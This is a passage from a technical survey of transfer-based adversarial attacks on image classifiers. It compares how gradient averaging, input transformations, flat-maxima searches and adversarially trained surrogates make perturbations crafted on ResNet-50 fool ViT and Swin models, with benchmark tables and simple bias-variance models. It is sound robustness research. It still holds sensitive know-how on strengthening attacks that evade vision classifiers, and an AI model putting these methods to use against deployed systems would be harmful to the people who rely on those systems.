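The target's gradient presumably contains noise too. If its proportions are also 1 to 3, the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 0.10, and averaging the surrogate's gradient raises it to about 0.22. This would fit Wang, Zheng and colleagues' finding that standard models' gradients hardly align on clean images, although attacks that average gradients transfer fairly well between these models.

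The calculation assumes that the shared part stays the same from one draw to the next, and that the noise averages to zero and is independent between draws. It also leaves out anything that is peculiar to the surrogate but the same in every draw, such as a preference for patterns that only convolutional networks use. If this bias has length $b$, the noise has length $\sigma$, and all the parts are perpendicular, the cosine after averaging $N$ draws is

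$$\cos=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2+\sigma^2/N}} .$$

With $b=2$ and $\sigma=3$, averaging nine draws raises the cosine from 0.27 to 0.41, and no number of draws can raise it above 0.45. Draws from nearby points also share some noise, which acts like bias. The error an attack can remove therefore depends on what it varies between draws.

### Averaging over steps and nearby points

Momentum takes the least computation of any form of averaging, because it reuses gradients the attack has already computed. With $\mu=1$, the tenth step follows the sum of ten normalised gradients, but the first step relies on one. The gradients come from successive points on one path, so much of their noise probably repeats. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, momentum nearly doubles I-FGSM's rates, to 14.5% on ViT and 28.1% on Swin. A variant that computes each gradient slightly ahead, in the momentum's direction,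 raises them only to 15.4% and 29.7%.

Variance tuning takes extra samples around the current image. It calculates the difference between the average gradient in a neighbourhood and the gradient at the centre,

$$V(x)=\mathbb E_u\big[\nabla J(x+u)\big]-\nabla J(x),$$

where $u$ is a random change to every colour value. Despite the name, $V$ is a difference between gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. The attack adds $V$ to the current gradient before updating the momentum. If both belong to the same point, $\nabla J(x)$ cancels and only the neighbourhood average remains. The original method takes $V$ from the previous step, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, so it combines a fresh gradient with a slightly outdated correction.

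The neighbourhood average is also the gradient of an averaged loss:

$$\mathbb E_u\big[\nabla J(x+u)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb E_u\big[J(x+u)\big].$$

Averaging mostly removes bumps in the loss that are much narrower than the neighbourhood, while keeping broad slopes. This should help transfer if two models' losses differ in local detail but share a broader slope. Averaging smooths the loss across nearby images, not the gradient across pixels, so the averaged gradient can still contain fine spatial detail.

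Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, ran variance tuning with 20 samples per step and a neighbourhood 1.5 times as wide as the budget. With a budget of 16/255, a sample can therefore differ from the current image by up to 24/255 per value. This doesn't break the budget, because the attack uses the samples only to compute gradients. In the benchmark, variance tuning reaches 31.9% on ViT and 53.5% on Swin.

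Other methods average gradients sampled along a line. One samples along the previous step's average gradient and does about as well on Swin (53.1%) but worse on ViT (25.2%). Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, average 20 gradients at equal intervals between a black image and the current one, then multiply each entry of the average by the pixel's brightness. They chose these "integrated gradients" because they look more similar across convolutional networks and ViTs than ordinary gradients do. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, their attack beat MI-FGSM by an average of 30.1 percentage points on three convolutional targets and 21.9 on five transformers, so averaging can also help when the surrogate is a transformer. In the benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reaches 24.8% on ViT and 44.3% on Swin,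 less than variance tuning.

### Transformed images and blurred gradients

An attack can also vary the image in ways that ought not to change its label. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the general form:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb E_T\big[J\big(T(x+\delta),y\big)\big].$$

Here $T$ is a random transformation, and the perturbation has to raise the average loss over random draws of $T$. The attack backpropagates through $T$, so the gradient is still with respect to the pixels of the original image.

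At each step, DIM randomly resizes the image, randomly pads it to a fixed size and computes a single gradient. Momentum then averages the gradients from the ten differently transformed images. DIM reaches 27.5% on ViT and 45.3% on Swin with the same number of gradient computations as plain MI-FGSM.

Resizing may be so effective because it moves the image's details relative to the surrogate's pooling windows and strides. ResNet-50's pooling and strided layers leave regular fine patterns in its gradient, which can repeat from step to step and act as bias if the image stays in place. Varying the image's position and scale also varies these patterns, so averaging can reduce them. This explanation is only plausible, and it assumes that the surrogate's gradient contains such patterns. Random resizing can even reduce transfer from an adversarially trained surrogate.

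Using several resized copies per step raises the rates to 48.2% and 71.4%. Using about five darker copies of the image gives 24.5% and 43.5%, and mixing in small amounts of other images gives 32.5% and 58.2%. The choice of transformation therefore matters, as well as the number of samples.

The translation-invariant method, TIM, starts from the same idea but ends up as a filter. Let $S_k$ shift an image by $k$ pixels, with $k$ covering both directions, and let $w_k$ be weights that decrease with distance. The average gradient over shifted copies is

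$$\sum_k w_k\,S_{-k}\big[(\nabla J)(S_kx)\big],$$

where $(\nabla J)(S_kx)$ is the gradient at the shifted image and $S_{-k}$ moves it back into place. To avoid computing a gradient for every shift, TIM assumes that $(\nabla J)(S_kx)\approx(\nabla J)(x)$. The sum then becomes

$$\sum_k w_k\,S_{-k}\big[\nabla J(x)\big]=W*\nabla J(x),$$

which is the original gradient blurred with a kernel $W$, usually a Gaussian.

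The assumption is questionable. If small shifts didn't affect the surrogate's loss at all, its gradient would move with the image, and moving it back would return the original gradient, so averaging over shifts would not blur it. The kernel is therefore better understood as a filter that removes fine detail than as a way to average over shifts with less computation. Neighbouring pixels in the blurred gradient mostly have the same sign, so the sign step puts more of the perturbation budget into coarse patches.

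### Searching for flat maxima

Another group of attacks looks for a perturbed image whose neighbours also have a high loss on the surrogate. If the target's loss resembles a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may miss the target's peak, while one in the middle of a broad plateau should still have a high loss on the target.

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) expresses this idea directly. It maximises the lowest loss within a radius $\xi$ of the perturbed image:

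$$\max_{x'}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\xi}J(x'+n,y).$$

Solving the inner problem requires its own gradient steps. In Qiu and colleagues' settings, RAP takes 400 outer steps, with ten inner steps for each one after the first 100, for a total of about 3,400 gradient computations. In the benchmark it reaches 23.8% on ViT and 53.7% on Swin, no better overall than variance tuning.

PGN, short for penalising gradient norm, subtracts the steepness of the loss from the loss itself, so it maximises $J-\lambda\|\nabla J\|_2$ at randomly sampled points near the current image. The gradient of the penalty contains second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. PGN approximates them by comparing gradients at two nearby points. With $g=\nabla J(x)$ and a short distance $r$,

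$$\nabla\big(J-\lambda\|\nabla J\|_2\big)\approx\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{r}\Big)\nabla J(x)+\frac{\lambda}{r}\,\nabla J\Big(x-r\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\Big).$$

When $\lambda$ is smaller than $r$, the search for flat regions becomes a weighted average of two gradients, one at the sampled point and one a short step downhill from it. PGN averages the result over all samples and reaches 50.1% on ViT and 73.6% on Swin.

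Qiu and colleagues' method does better with fewer gradients. They first called it neighbourhood conditional sampling, and the benchmark lists it under its later name, MEF. It looks for a region where the loss is high on average and varies little:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb E(J)-\lambda\,\sigma(J),$$

where the mean and the standard deviation $\sigma(J)$ are taken over 20 samples within twice the budget. Before computing each gradient, MEF moves the sample by 0.15 times the budget towards a point where this objective should be lower. Finding that point properly would require more gradients, so MEF estimates the direction from the gradients of the previous two steps. Those gradients belong to other random points, which makes the estimate rough, but it costs nothing. MEF reaches 68.4% on ViT and 88.3% on Swin, the highest rates of any gradient-based attack in the benchmark.

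The standard deviation probably contributes little to this result. Differentiating the objective gives sample $i$, with loss $J_i$, a weight proportional to

$$1-\lambda\,\frac{J_i-\mathbb E(J)}{\sigma(J)},$$

so samples with a low loss count slightly more. Qiu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the step size divided by the number of steps, about 0.0006 if the step is 1.6/255. The weights then differ from one by less than half a percent. In practice, MEF is close to a plain average over samples that it has moved in a useful direction.

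It is also unclear how much of PGN's advantage comes from flatness. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared several attacks using the same five samples per step and the same neighbourhood, 1.5 times the budget. From ResNet-50, PGN beat variance tuning by 8.0 points on ViT and 6.5 on Swin, compared with 18.2 and 20.1 points in the benchmark. Qiu and colleagues ran PGN with a neighbourhood three times the budget, twice as wide as the one for variance tuning. If the benchmark did the same, width may explain part of its larger gap. Peng and colleagues found that with their own attack, transfer to transformers kept improving until the neighbourhood was about 2.5 times the budget, whereas transfer to ordinary convolutional targets peaked at 1.5. PGN also needs two gradients per sample. In Peng and colleagues' comparison,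 GRA, an attack that averages nearby gradients and reduces the change to values whose direction keeps reversing, came within 2.2 points of PGN on ViT and 1.7 on Swin without a flatness term.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced PGN, acknowledges that experiments support the link between flatness and transfer but that a theoretical analysis is lacking. Zhang and colleagues object that PGN can settle in "deceptive" flat regions, where the loss looks flat locally but changes sharply close by, and that RAP can get stuck in a poor local region if its search steps or radius are too small. They propose a combined penalty on the change in loss and the size of the gradient. Peng and colleagues also argue that existing methods concentrate too much on the sharpest nearby point, and they test for flatness in a different direction. Their attack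 beats PGN by only 0.5 points on ViT and 1.3 on Swin with 1,000 images, so the exact definition of flatness seems to matter less than sampling widely.

### OPS and the cost of more samples

OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, samples both nearby points and transformed images. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*, describe one step as follows:

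1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Draw $N_e$ random changes from neighbourhoods between 0.5 and 3 times the budget.
3. For each of them, draw $N_p$ chains of one to four transformations, including rescaled brightness, random resizing and common data augmentations.
4. Compute a gradient for every combination, average all the gradients and pass the result to MI-FGSM.

An attack of $T$ steps needs $T(N_eN_p+1)$ gradient computations. Guo and colleagues used a ResNet-18 surrogate, ten steps, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 1,000 ImageNet validation images.

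| Samples per step | Gradient computations | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 260 | 58.7% | 82.1% |
| 10 × 10 | 1,010 | 71.2% | 89.9% |
| 30 × 30 | 9,010 | 76.3% | 93.6% |

Roughly quadrupling the computation adds 12.5 points on ViT, but the next ninefold increase adds only 5.1. Guo and colleagues found that the gains level off when $N_e$ and $N_p$ are around 20. The noise calculation predicts a plateau, because more samples reduce $\sigma^2/N$ but leave the bias unchanged. However, the curve can't be used to estimate the bias, because the transfer rate isn't a cosine.

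Guo and colleagues instead liken averaging over transformations to attacking many models at once, since a surrogate that first resizes its input is formally a different model. They argue that the target lies near the surrogate in the space of all classifiers, and that the transformed surrogates sample this neighbourhood. But they define the distance between two classifiers as the difference between their average losses. By that measure, two equally accurate models are close even if they use entirely different features, so their closeness is no reason to expect perturbations to transfer between them.

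The transfer rates in the next table come from the benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255, and all 1,000 images counted. The gradient computation counts are based on ten steps, with 20 samples per step for methods that use nearby samples, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. The range for OPS comes from Guo and colleagues. The benchmark may have used different numbers of samples, so the counts are only a guide.

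| Attack | What it averages over | Gradient computations | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | steps | 10 | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| TIM | steps and neighbouring pixels | 10 | 15.3% | 19.0% |
| Random resizing | steps and resized images | 10 | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Variance tuning | steps and nearby points | 210 | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| PGN | steps and pairs of nearby points | 400 | 50.1% | 73.6% |
| MEF | steps and shifted nearby points | 200 | 68.4% | 88.3% |
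| OPS | steps, nearby points and transformed images | 260 to 9,010 | 90.6% | 96.3% |

Random resizing comes within 4.4 points of variance tuning on ViT while using about a twentieth as many gradients. When Guo and colleagues plotted success on ViT against running time, random resizing and its version with several copies per step also beat OPS at similar running times. They attribute this to OPS drawing its transformations at random, so with few samples it often misses resizing, which is more effective than most of the others. OPS is the better choice only when the attacker can use many samples.

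The useful number of samples also depends on the target. In Peng and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, extra samples stopped helping after about 15 per step against ordinary convolutional targets and after about 25 against transformers. When a convolutional target already misclassifies more than 90% of the images, a better gradient can't raise that rate much further.

OPS is less dominant in targeted attacks. In the benchmark, it makes ViT predict the chosen label on 13.0% of images and Swin on 24.8%. The attack that learns which transformations to combine does much better on both models and reaches 41.5% on ViT.

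### Why the Gaussian kernel affects ViT and Swin differently

TIM is the only method in the table that lowers the rate on Swin. Three studies report results for both momentum alone and momentum with a Gaussian kernel, all using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. Wang, Gao and Xu tested ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, while the other two studies list their models only as ViT and Swin.

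| Study | Images counted | ViT, momentum | ViT, with kernel | Swin, momentum | Swin, with kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | all 1,000 | 14.5% | 15.3% | 28.1% | 19.0% |
| Wang, Gao and Xu | 5,000 that ResNet-50 classifies correctly | 29.3% | 29.3% | 45.7% | 31.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | 1,000, nearly all correct before the attack | 49.5% | 60.5% | 45.1% | 49.4% |

The kernel narrows the gap between ViT and Swin from 13.6 to 3.7 points in the first study and from 16.4 to 2.3 points in the second, almost entirely because the attack gets worse on Swin. In Peng and colleagues' study, the kernel improves the attack on both targets, but more on ViT, which was already easier to fool, so the gap widens. The results conflict on whether the kernel helps, but in all three studies its effect on the attack is more favorable on ViT than on Swin.

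Odds, the number of images an attack fools for each one it doesn't, let us compare this change with those from the other methods. With momentum alone, the odds on Swin in the benchmark are 2.3 times those on ViT. The ratio stays between 2.2 and 3.5 for random resizing, variance tuning, PGN, MEF and OPS. OPS brings the two rates within 6 points of each other, but its ratio is still 2.7, so the small gap mostly reflects how close both rates are to 100%. TIM's ratio is 1.3. The kernel also lowers the ratio from 2.0 to 1.1 in Wang, Gao and Xu's study and from 0.84 to 0.64 in Peng and colleagues'. Removing noise should help against both targets, so the kernel evidently does something else.

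A possible explanation is that Swin responds to fine detail in ResNet-50's perturbations and ViT mostly doesn't. Blurring removes this detail and leaves more of the budget for coarse patterns. On ViT, the effects of losing fine detail and gaining coarse patterns would roughly cancel out, whereas on Swin the effect of losing fine detail would be larger. The kernel does seem to make perturbations coarse enough to affect results, since it raises the benchmark's rate from 13.3% to 32.3% on a classifier protected by diffusion purification, which adds noise and then removes it.

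Results on Wang, Gao and Xu's other targets suggest that patch size might explain which models the kernel affects most. The kernel lowered the rate by 9 to 15 points on all five convolutional networks and by 14 on Swin-T, but by only 3 on MLP-Mixer-B/16, which has ViT-B/16's patch size but no attention. ViT-B/16's low starting rate doesn't fully explain its small change. If ViT-B/16 had lost the same proportion as Swin-T, its rate would have fallen by about 9 points, which would be easy to detect with 5,000 images.

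Restoring the fine detail gives mixed support to the frequency explanation. Season strengthens whatever fine detail remains in TIM's blurred gradient. When Wang, Gao and Xu applied it there, the rate on Swin-T rose from 31.6% to 49.1%, almost the same as Season's rate without the kernel (49.4%), which fits the explanation. But the rate on ViT-B/16 also rose, from 29.3% to 40.4%, which would be unexpected if fine detail hardly mattered for that model. Season also changes the momentum and removes overlap between the bands, so the extra detail may not be the cause. Kim and colleagues' experiments are also hard to reconcile with a sharp difference between Swin and ViT, because Swin-B and ViT-B/16 both responded most to changes in phase.

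One could test the explanation by removing all patterns finer than a chosen width from finished ResNet-50 perturbations and rescaling the rest to the same budget. Repeating this for widths from 2 to 32 pixels would give a curve for each target. If the explanation is right, Swin-B's rate should start to fall at a smaller width than ViT-B/16's. Adding ConvNeXt-B would help separate the effect of patch size from that of attention, since it should behave like Swin-B if patch size is responsible. All the targets would need similar training.

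Kernel width might also explain why the studies disagree. Peng and colleagues used a 7×7 kernel, and a wider one would remove more of the detail that Swin may rely on. Testing several widths on the same models would show whether it does. Averaging gradients over actually shifted images would be a useful control. If that doesn't lower the rate on Swin, the loss comes from TIM's approximation rather than from translation invariance.

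### Are ViT gradients noisier?

If ViT-B/16's gradients are noisier than those of a convolutional network, averaging should matter more when ViT-B/16 is the surrogate. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* that they are noisier, and their measurements on CIFAR-10 seem to support this. They calculated the average length of the input gradient in each batch of images, then divided the standard deviation of these averages across batches by their mean. The result was 0.345 for ViT-B/16, 0.268 for DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for ResNet-18.

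Their measure compares the lengths of gradients for different images, whereas averaging reduces changes in the gradient's direction around one image. A model whose gradient pointed in a new random direction at every nearby point would score zero if the length never changed, while one with perfectly steady directions would score high if some batches contained more difficult images. MI-FGSM also normalises every gradient, which removes most of the variation in length. Wei and colleagues report that a measure of directional stability is more spread out for ViT-B/16, but that measure concerns the direction in which the model's output probabilities change fastest, not the gradient of the loss.

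Wei and colleagues also note that ViTs tend to underfit when trained from scratch on small image datasets such as CIFAR-10, so the result may not hold for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet.

A more direct measurement would take one ImageNet image, compute the surrogate's gradient at many random points around it, and average the cosine between pairs of these gradients. In the noise calculation, this average equals

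$$\frac{1+b^2}{1+b^2+\sigma^2},$$

or 0.1 for a shared part of length 1, noise of length 3 and no bias. A low value would mean that averaging has a lot of noise to remove. It wouldn't show how well the averaged gradient transfers, because a strong bias also makes the gradients agree with one another. Comparing ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B in this way requires no target model.

Until someone makes that comparison, the best evidence is indirect. In Jiang and Chen's experiments, random resizing helped more when the surrogate was Swin-B than when it was ViT-B/16. If the gain depends mainly on how noisy the surrogate's gradients are, Swin-B's gradients are noisier than ViT-B/16's.

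## Surrogates trained to have smoother gradients

An attacker can start with a surrogate whose gradient has little noise, as an alternative to averaging the noise out during the attack. Adversarial training produces such models as a side effect. Plain MI-FGSM fools ViT-B/16 on 82.3% of images when the surrogate is an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 34.9% when it is a standard ResNet-50, using ten gradient computations in both cases.

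### How adversarial training changes the gradient

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images themselves. Adversarial training lowers the highest loss within a small distance of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{\text{train}}} J_\theta(x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the training budget, which is separate from any later attack's budget. A few steps of PGD usually approximate the maximum for each image. Under the maximum norm, the highest loss is roughly $J(x,y)+\epsilon_{\text{train}}\|\nabla_x J\|_1$, so this training penalises large input gradients. It also discourages the model from relying on faint patterns that a perturbation of size $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ can reverse.

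The remaining gradient is steadier and coarser. Jiang and Chen measured both properties on 200 ImageNet images. Their measure of steadiness, local gradient consistency, is the average cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradients at five nearby points:

$$\text{LGC}(x)=\frac15\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x),\ \nabla_x J(x+\xi_k)\big),$$

where each $\xi_k$ changes every colour value by a random amount of up to 1/255. Their high-frequency share is the part of the gradient's log-magnitude spectrum that lies above half of the highest frequency.

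| Model | Training | Gradient consistency | High-frequency share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| ConvNeXt-B | standard | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | standard | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Swin-B | standard | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | adversarial, 4/255 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| ViT-B (Mo) | adversarial, 8/255 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

By this direct measure, Swin-B has the noisiest gradients of the four standard models and ViT-B/16 the steadiest, as their gains from random resizing suggested. ViT-B/16's gradients are also steadier than ResNet-50's, the opposite of what Wei and colleagues concluded from CIFAR-10. Jiang and Chen suspect that Swin-B's shifted windows make its gradient jump from place to place, but they didn't test this.

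The high-frequency shares use log magnitudes, so they aren't comparable with Season's energy ratios. Swin-B's share is close to those of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, and all three are well above ViT-B/16's. Neither Swin-B nor ConvNeXt-B has max-pooling, so max-pooling can't be the only source of fine detail in a gradient.

### Why a little robustness helps and a lot can hurt

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* found in 2021 that robust surrogates trained with a small budget made untargeted perturbations transfer slightly better and targeted ones much better. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon then tested ResNet-50 surrogates on a wider range of targets, including transformers, in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, towards randomly chosen wrong labels, using 300 steps and an attack budget of 16/255. The training budgets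 in the next table limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation. A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224×224 image, changes each colour value by about a fifteenth of a brightness step.

| Training budget | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 77.9% | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 84.0% | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 67.0% | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

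Convolutional targets were easiest to fool when the surrogate's training budget was about 0.1, while the two transformers in the table were easier to fool at 1. Springer and colleagues suggest that a strongly robust surrogate does not use many of the fragile features that standard targets rely on, so attacks computed on it leave those features unchanged. They also found that the internal features of slightly robust networks overlap with those of every standard network they tested, whereas two standard networks may share few features.

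Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, described the effect as a trade-off between the smoothness of the surrogate's loss and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. They measured smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which indicates how fast the gradient can change as the image changes. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the surrogate kept getting smoother as the perturbation budget in adversarial training grew, but its gradients also became less similar to those of standard targets, so transfer rose at first and then fell.

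The noise calculation from the previous section can reproduce this pattern with illustrative numbers. With noise $\sigma=3$ and surrogate-specific bias $b=2$, the cosine between a single gradient and the shared part is 0.27. Mild adversarial training might reduce the noise to 0.5 without changing the bias, which would raise the cosine to 0.44. If stronger training doubled the bias to 4, the cosine would fall to 0.24, even with the noise still at 0.5.

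Zhang and colleagues propose that gradient similarity falls because perturbed training images lie outside the range of natural ones, which shifts the data the model learns from. They tested this with four common training techniques that also alter the data: mixing two images, pasting part of one image into another, cutting out patches, and softening the labels. All four reduced gradient similarity and produced worse surrogates. Their best surrogates were trained using sharpness-aware minimisation with a direct penalty on the input gradient, which smooths the loss without altering the images.

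### A controlled sweep of the training budget

Jiang and Chen repeated the comparison with ViT-B and Swin-B as targets. Their surrogates were five published ResNet-50s, adversarially trained with the same recipe but different perturbation budgets, this time measured in the maximum norm. The table gives MI-FGSM's transfer rates over all 500 ImageNet images, with an attack budget of 16/255. The rates with random resizing are averages over three seeds.

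| Training budget | ViT-B, plain | ViT-B, with resizing | Swin-B, plain | Swin-B, with resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 34.4% | 50.4% | 41.2% | 54.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 91.8% | 91.1% | 88.4% | 82.9% |
| 1/255 | 90.0% | 90.1% | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| 2/255 | 87.8% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 4/255 | 78.8% | 71.4% | 62.2% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | 62.6% | 52.9% | 44.4% | 37.8% |

The plain attack works best from the least robust of the five surrogates. At a training budget of 8/255, the advantage over the standard surrogate almost disappears on Swin-B but remains 28 points on ViT-B.

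The standard model may differ from the others in more than its training budget, because it probably has torchvision's newer weights, which were trained with strong data augmentation. If augmentation makes models worse surrogates, as Zhang and colleagues found, then part of the jump from 41.2% to 88.4% on Swin-B may come from the standard model being an unusually poor surrogate. This doesn't affect the decline from 88.4% to 44.4%, because those five models share a training recipe.

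### ViT-B/16 becomes easier to fool than Swin-B

Jiang and Chen's main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and five seeds for the random resizing. The robust surrogate was Engstrom's ResNet-50, adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. The rates include all images.

| Surrogate | Attack | InceptionV3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
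| Standard ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | 51.9% | 34.9% | 40.9% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | with resizing | 66.5% | 49.2% | 54.1% | 64.6% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | MI-FGSM | 86.0% | 82.3% | 68.6% | 66.9% | 76.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | with resizing | 80.9% | 75.5% | 55.5% | 50.7% | 65.7% |

Plain MI-FGSM fools Swin-B more often than ViT-B/16 with the standard surrogate, by 6.0 points, but fools ViT-B/16 more often with the robust surrogate, by 13.7 points.

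The reversal remains after adjusting for clean errors. These make up a larger part of the rate when few perturbations transfer, so if Swin-B were much less accurate than ViT-B/16 on clean images, it could look like the easier target only with the weaker, standard surrogate. But the two models have almost the same clean error, and the adjustment slightly widens both gaps, from 6.0 to 8.4 points with the standard surrogate and from 13.7 to 16.5 with the robust one. ViT-B/16 would have to misclassify about 54% of the clean images for clean error to explain the whole gap with the robust surrogate.

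The sweep shows the same reversal, and the gap widens as the training budget grows. ViT-B is 3.4 points easier to fool than Swin-B at 0.5/255, 9.4 points easier at 2/255 and 18.2 points easier at 8/255. Stronger adversarial training evidently makes the perturbations less suited to Swin-B in particular.

A likely reason is that robust surrogates produce coarse perturbations. Swin-B's gradient contains more fine detail than ViT-B/16's, so a coarse perturbation should match less of it. The Gaussian kernel also coarsens perturbations, and it shifted the balance of transfer towards ViT in three earlier studies. ConvNeXt-B's gradient has about the same high-frequency share as Swin-B's, and ConvNeXt-B is slightly harder to fool from the robust surrogate (66.9%, against 68.6% for Swin-B). InceptionV3 has a high-frequency share of 0.39, close to ViT-B/16's, and is the easiest of the four to fool.

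Jiang and Chen suggest instead that robust surrogates share meaningful directions with many architectures, which would explain their high transfer rates but not the ranking of the targets. If the coarseness explanation is right, the perturbations should become steadily coarser across the sweep as the ViT–Swin gap widens. Measuring their spectra would test this.

### Random resizing helps one surrogate and harms the other

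Jiang and Chen's main result, which they call the Scissors Effect, is that random resizing has opposite effects on the two surrogates. It raises the standard surrogate's rate by 14.3 points on ViT-B/16 and 13.2 on Swin-B, and lowers the robust surrogate's by 6.8 and 13.1. As the probability of resizing at each step increases from zero to one, the two surrogates' average rates move steadily in opposite directions. With resizing, the robust surrogate's average rate (65.7%) is still higher than the standard surrogate's (58.6%).

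That advantage depends on the attack budget. In a test at 4/255, plain MI-FGSM had a success rate of 34.9% from the robust surrogate and 32.5% from the standard one. Resizing raised the standard surrogate's rate to 47.1%, which makes it the better choice at that budget.

The harm extends beyond ResNet-50 and a single training recipe. Jiang and Chen tested five robust surrogates, including a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B, against Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. Resizing lowered the rate by 4.5 to 18.7 points for all nine surrogate-target pairs from different architecture families. They also added resizing to ten attacks published from 2018 to 2024, including MI-FGSM, with Engstrom's ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Swin-B as the target. All ten rates fell, but only four drops were clearly larger than sampling error.

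Random resizing combines a change of scale with a shift, so Jiang and Chen tested the two separately. Resizing alone hurt the robust surrogates by 9.7 points, and shifting alone hurt them by 2.3. Both helped the standard surrogates, shifting by 8.5 points and resizing by 4.4. Resizing blurs the image slightly because it interpolates between pixels. A sharper interpolation method reduced the average harm to the robust surrogate from 10.4 to 5.1 points, which suggests that blurring is part of the problem.

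The differences between targets support this. The robust surrogate lost 5.1 points on InceptionV3 and 6.8 on ViT-B/16, whose own gradients contain relatively little fine detail. It lost 12.6 on a standard ResNet-50, 13.1 on Swin-B and 16.2 on ConvNeXt-B, all with a high-frequency share of at least 0.55. Five targets are too few to establish the pattern, though. Blurring with a Gaussian kernel did more harm, cutting the rate on Swin-B from 67.6% to 49.2%, so even a robust surrogate's perturbation seems to contain some fine detail that Swin-B responds to.

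Springer and colleagues used random resizing and a Gaussian kernel in all their attacks. If the Scissors Effect applies to their surrogates, their results understate how much adversarial training helps, especially at the larger training budget. However, their models had a Euclidean training budget, which Jiang and Chen didn't test.

### The bias-variance account

Jiang and Chen explain the effect as a trade-off between bias and noise. Resizing biases the surrogate's gradient away from its original direction, but averaging over differently resized images reduces the noise. Resizing helps a standard surrogate overall because its gradient has a lot of noise to remove, whereas a robust surrogate's gradient has little, so the main effect is the added bias.

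A simplified model makes this precise. Let $\rho$ be the squared length of the gradient's steady part divided by the total variance of its noise. Let $c$ be the cosine between the steady part before and after resizing, and let $k$ describe how much noise is left after resizing and averaging. If the steady part is also the best direction for fooling the target, the gradient's alignment with that direction is

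$$A_{\text{plain}}=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}},\qquad A_{\text{resized}}=\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+k/\rho}} .$$

Suppose $c^2=0.9$ and $k=0.1$. With $\rho=1$, about the value for the standard ResNet-50, resizing raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.90. With $\rho=40$, close to the value for Engstrom's ResNet-50, it lowers the alignment from 0.99 to 0.95. The two formulas give equal results at

$$\rho^*=\frac{c^2-k}{1-c^2},$$

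which is 8 in this example. Resizing helps below that value and harms above it.

To test the explanation on real models, Jiang and Chen averaged 20 randomly resized gradients per image. They compared the variance of this average with the noise in a single ordinary gradient, and measured how far the average was from the ordinary gradient, relative to the ordinary gradient's length.

| Surrogate | $\rho$ | Variance ratio | Displacement | Effect of resizing on transfer |
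|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.98 | raises it |
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.93 | raises it |
| ViT-B/16 | 10.1 | 0.516 | 0.90 | raises it |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, 4/255 (Engstrom) | 37.3 | 1.384 | 0.92 | lowers it |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, 8/255 (Salman) | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.95 | lowers it |
| Adversarially trained ViT-B, 8/255 (Mo) | 6,502 | 134.5 | 0.59 | lowers it |

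The displacement is similar for most surrogates, but the variance ratio is below one for all six standard models in the full set and above one for eight of the nine robust ones. This difference between the two groups fits the account well. The exception among the robust models is Salman's ResNet-50 with a training budget of 8/255. Its gradient is as noisy as a standard model's, so resizing should help it, but resizing lowers its rate by 6.6 points on Swin-B and 9.7 on ViT-B.

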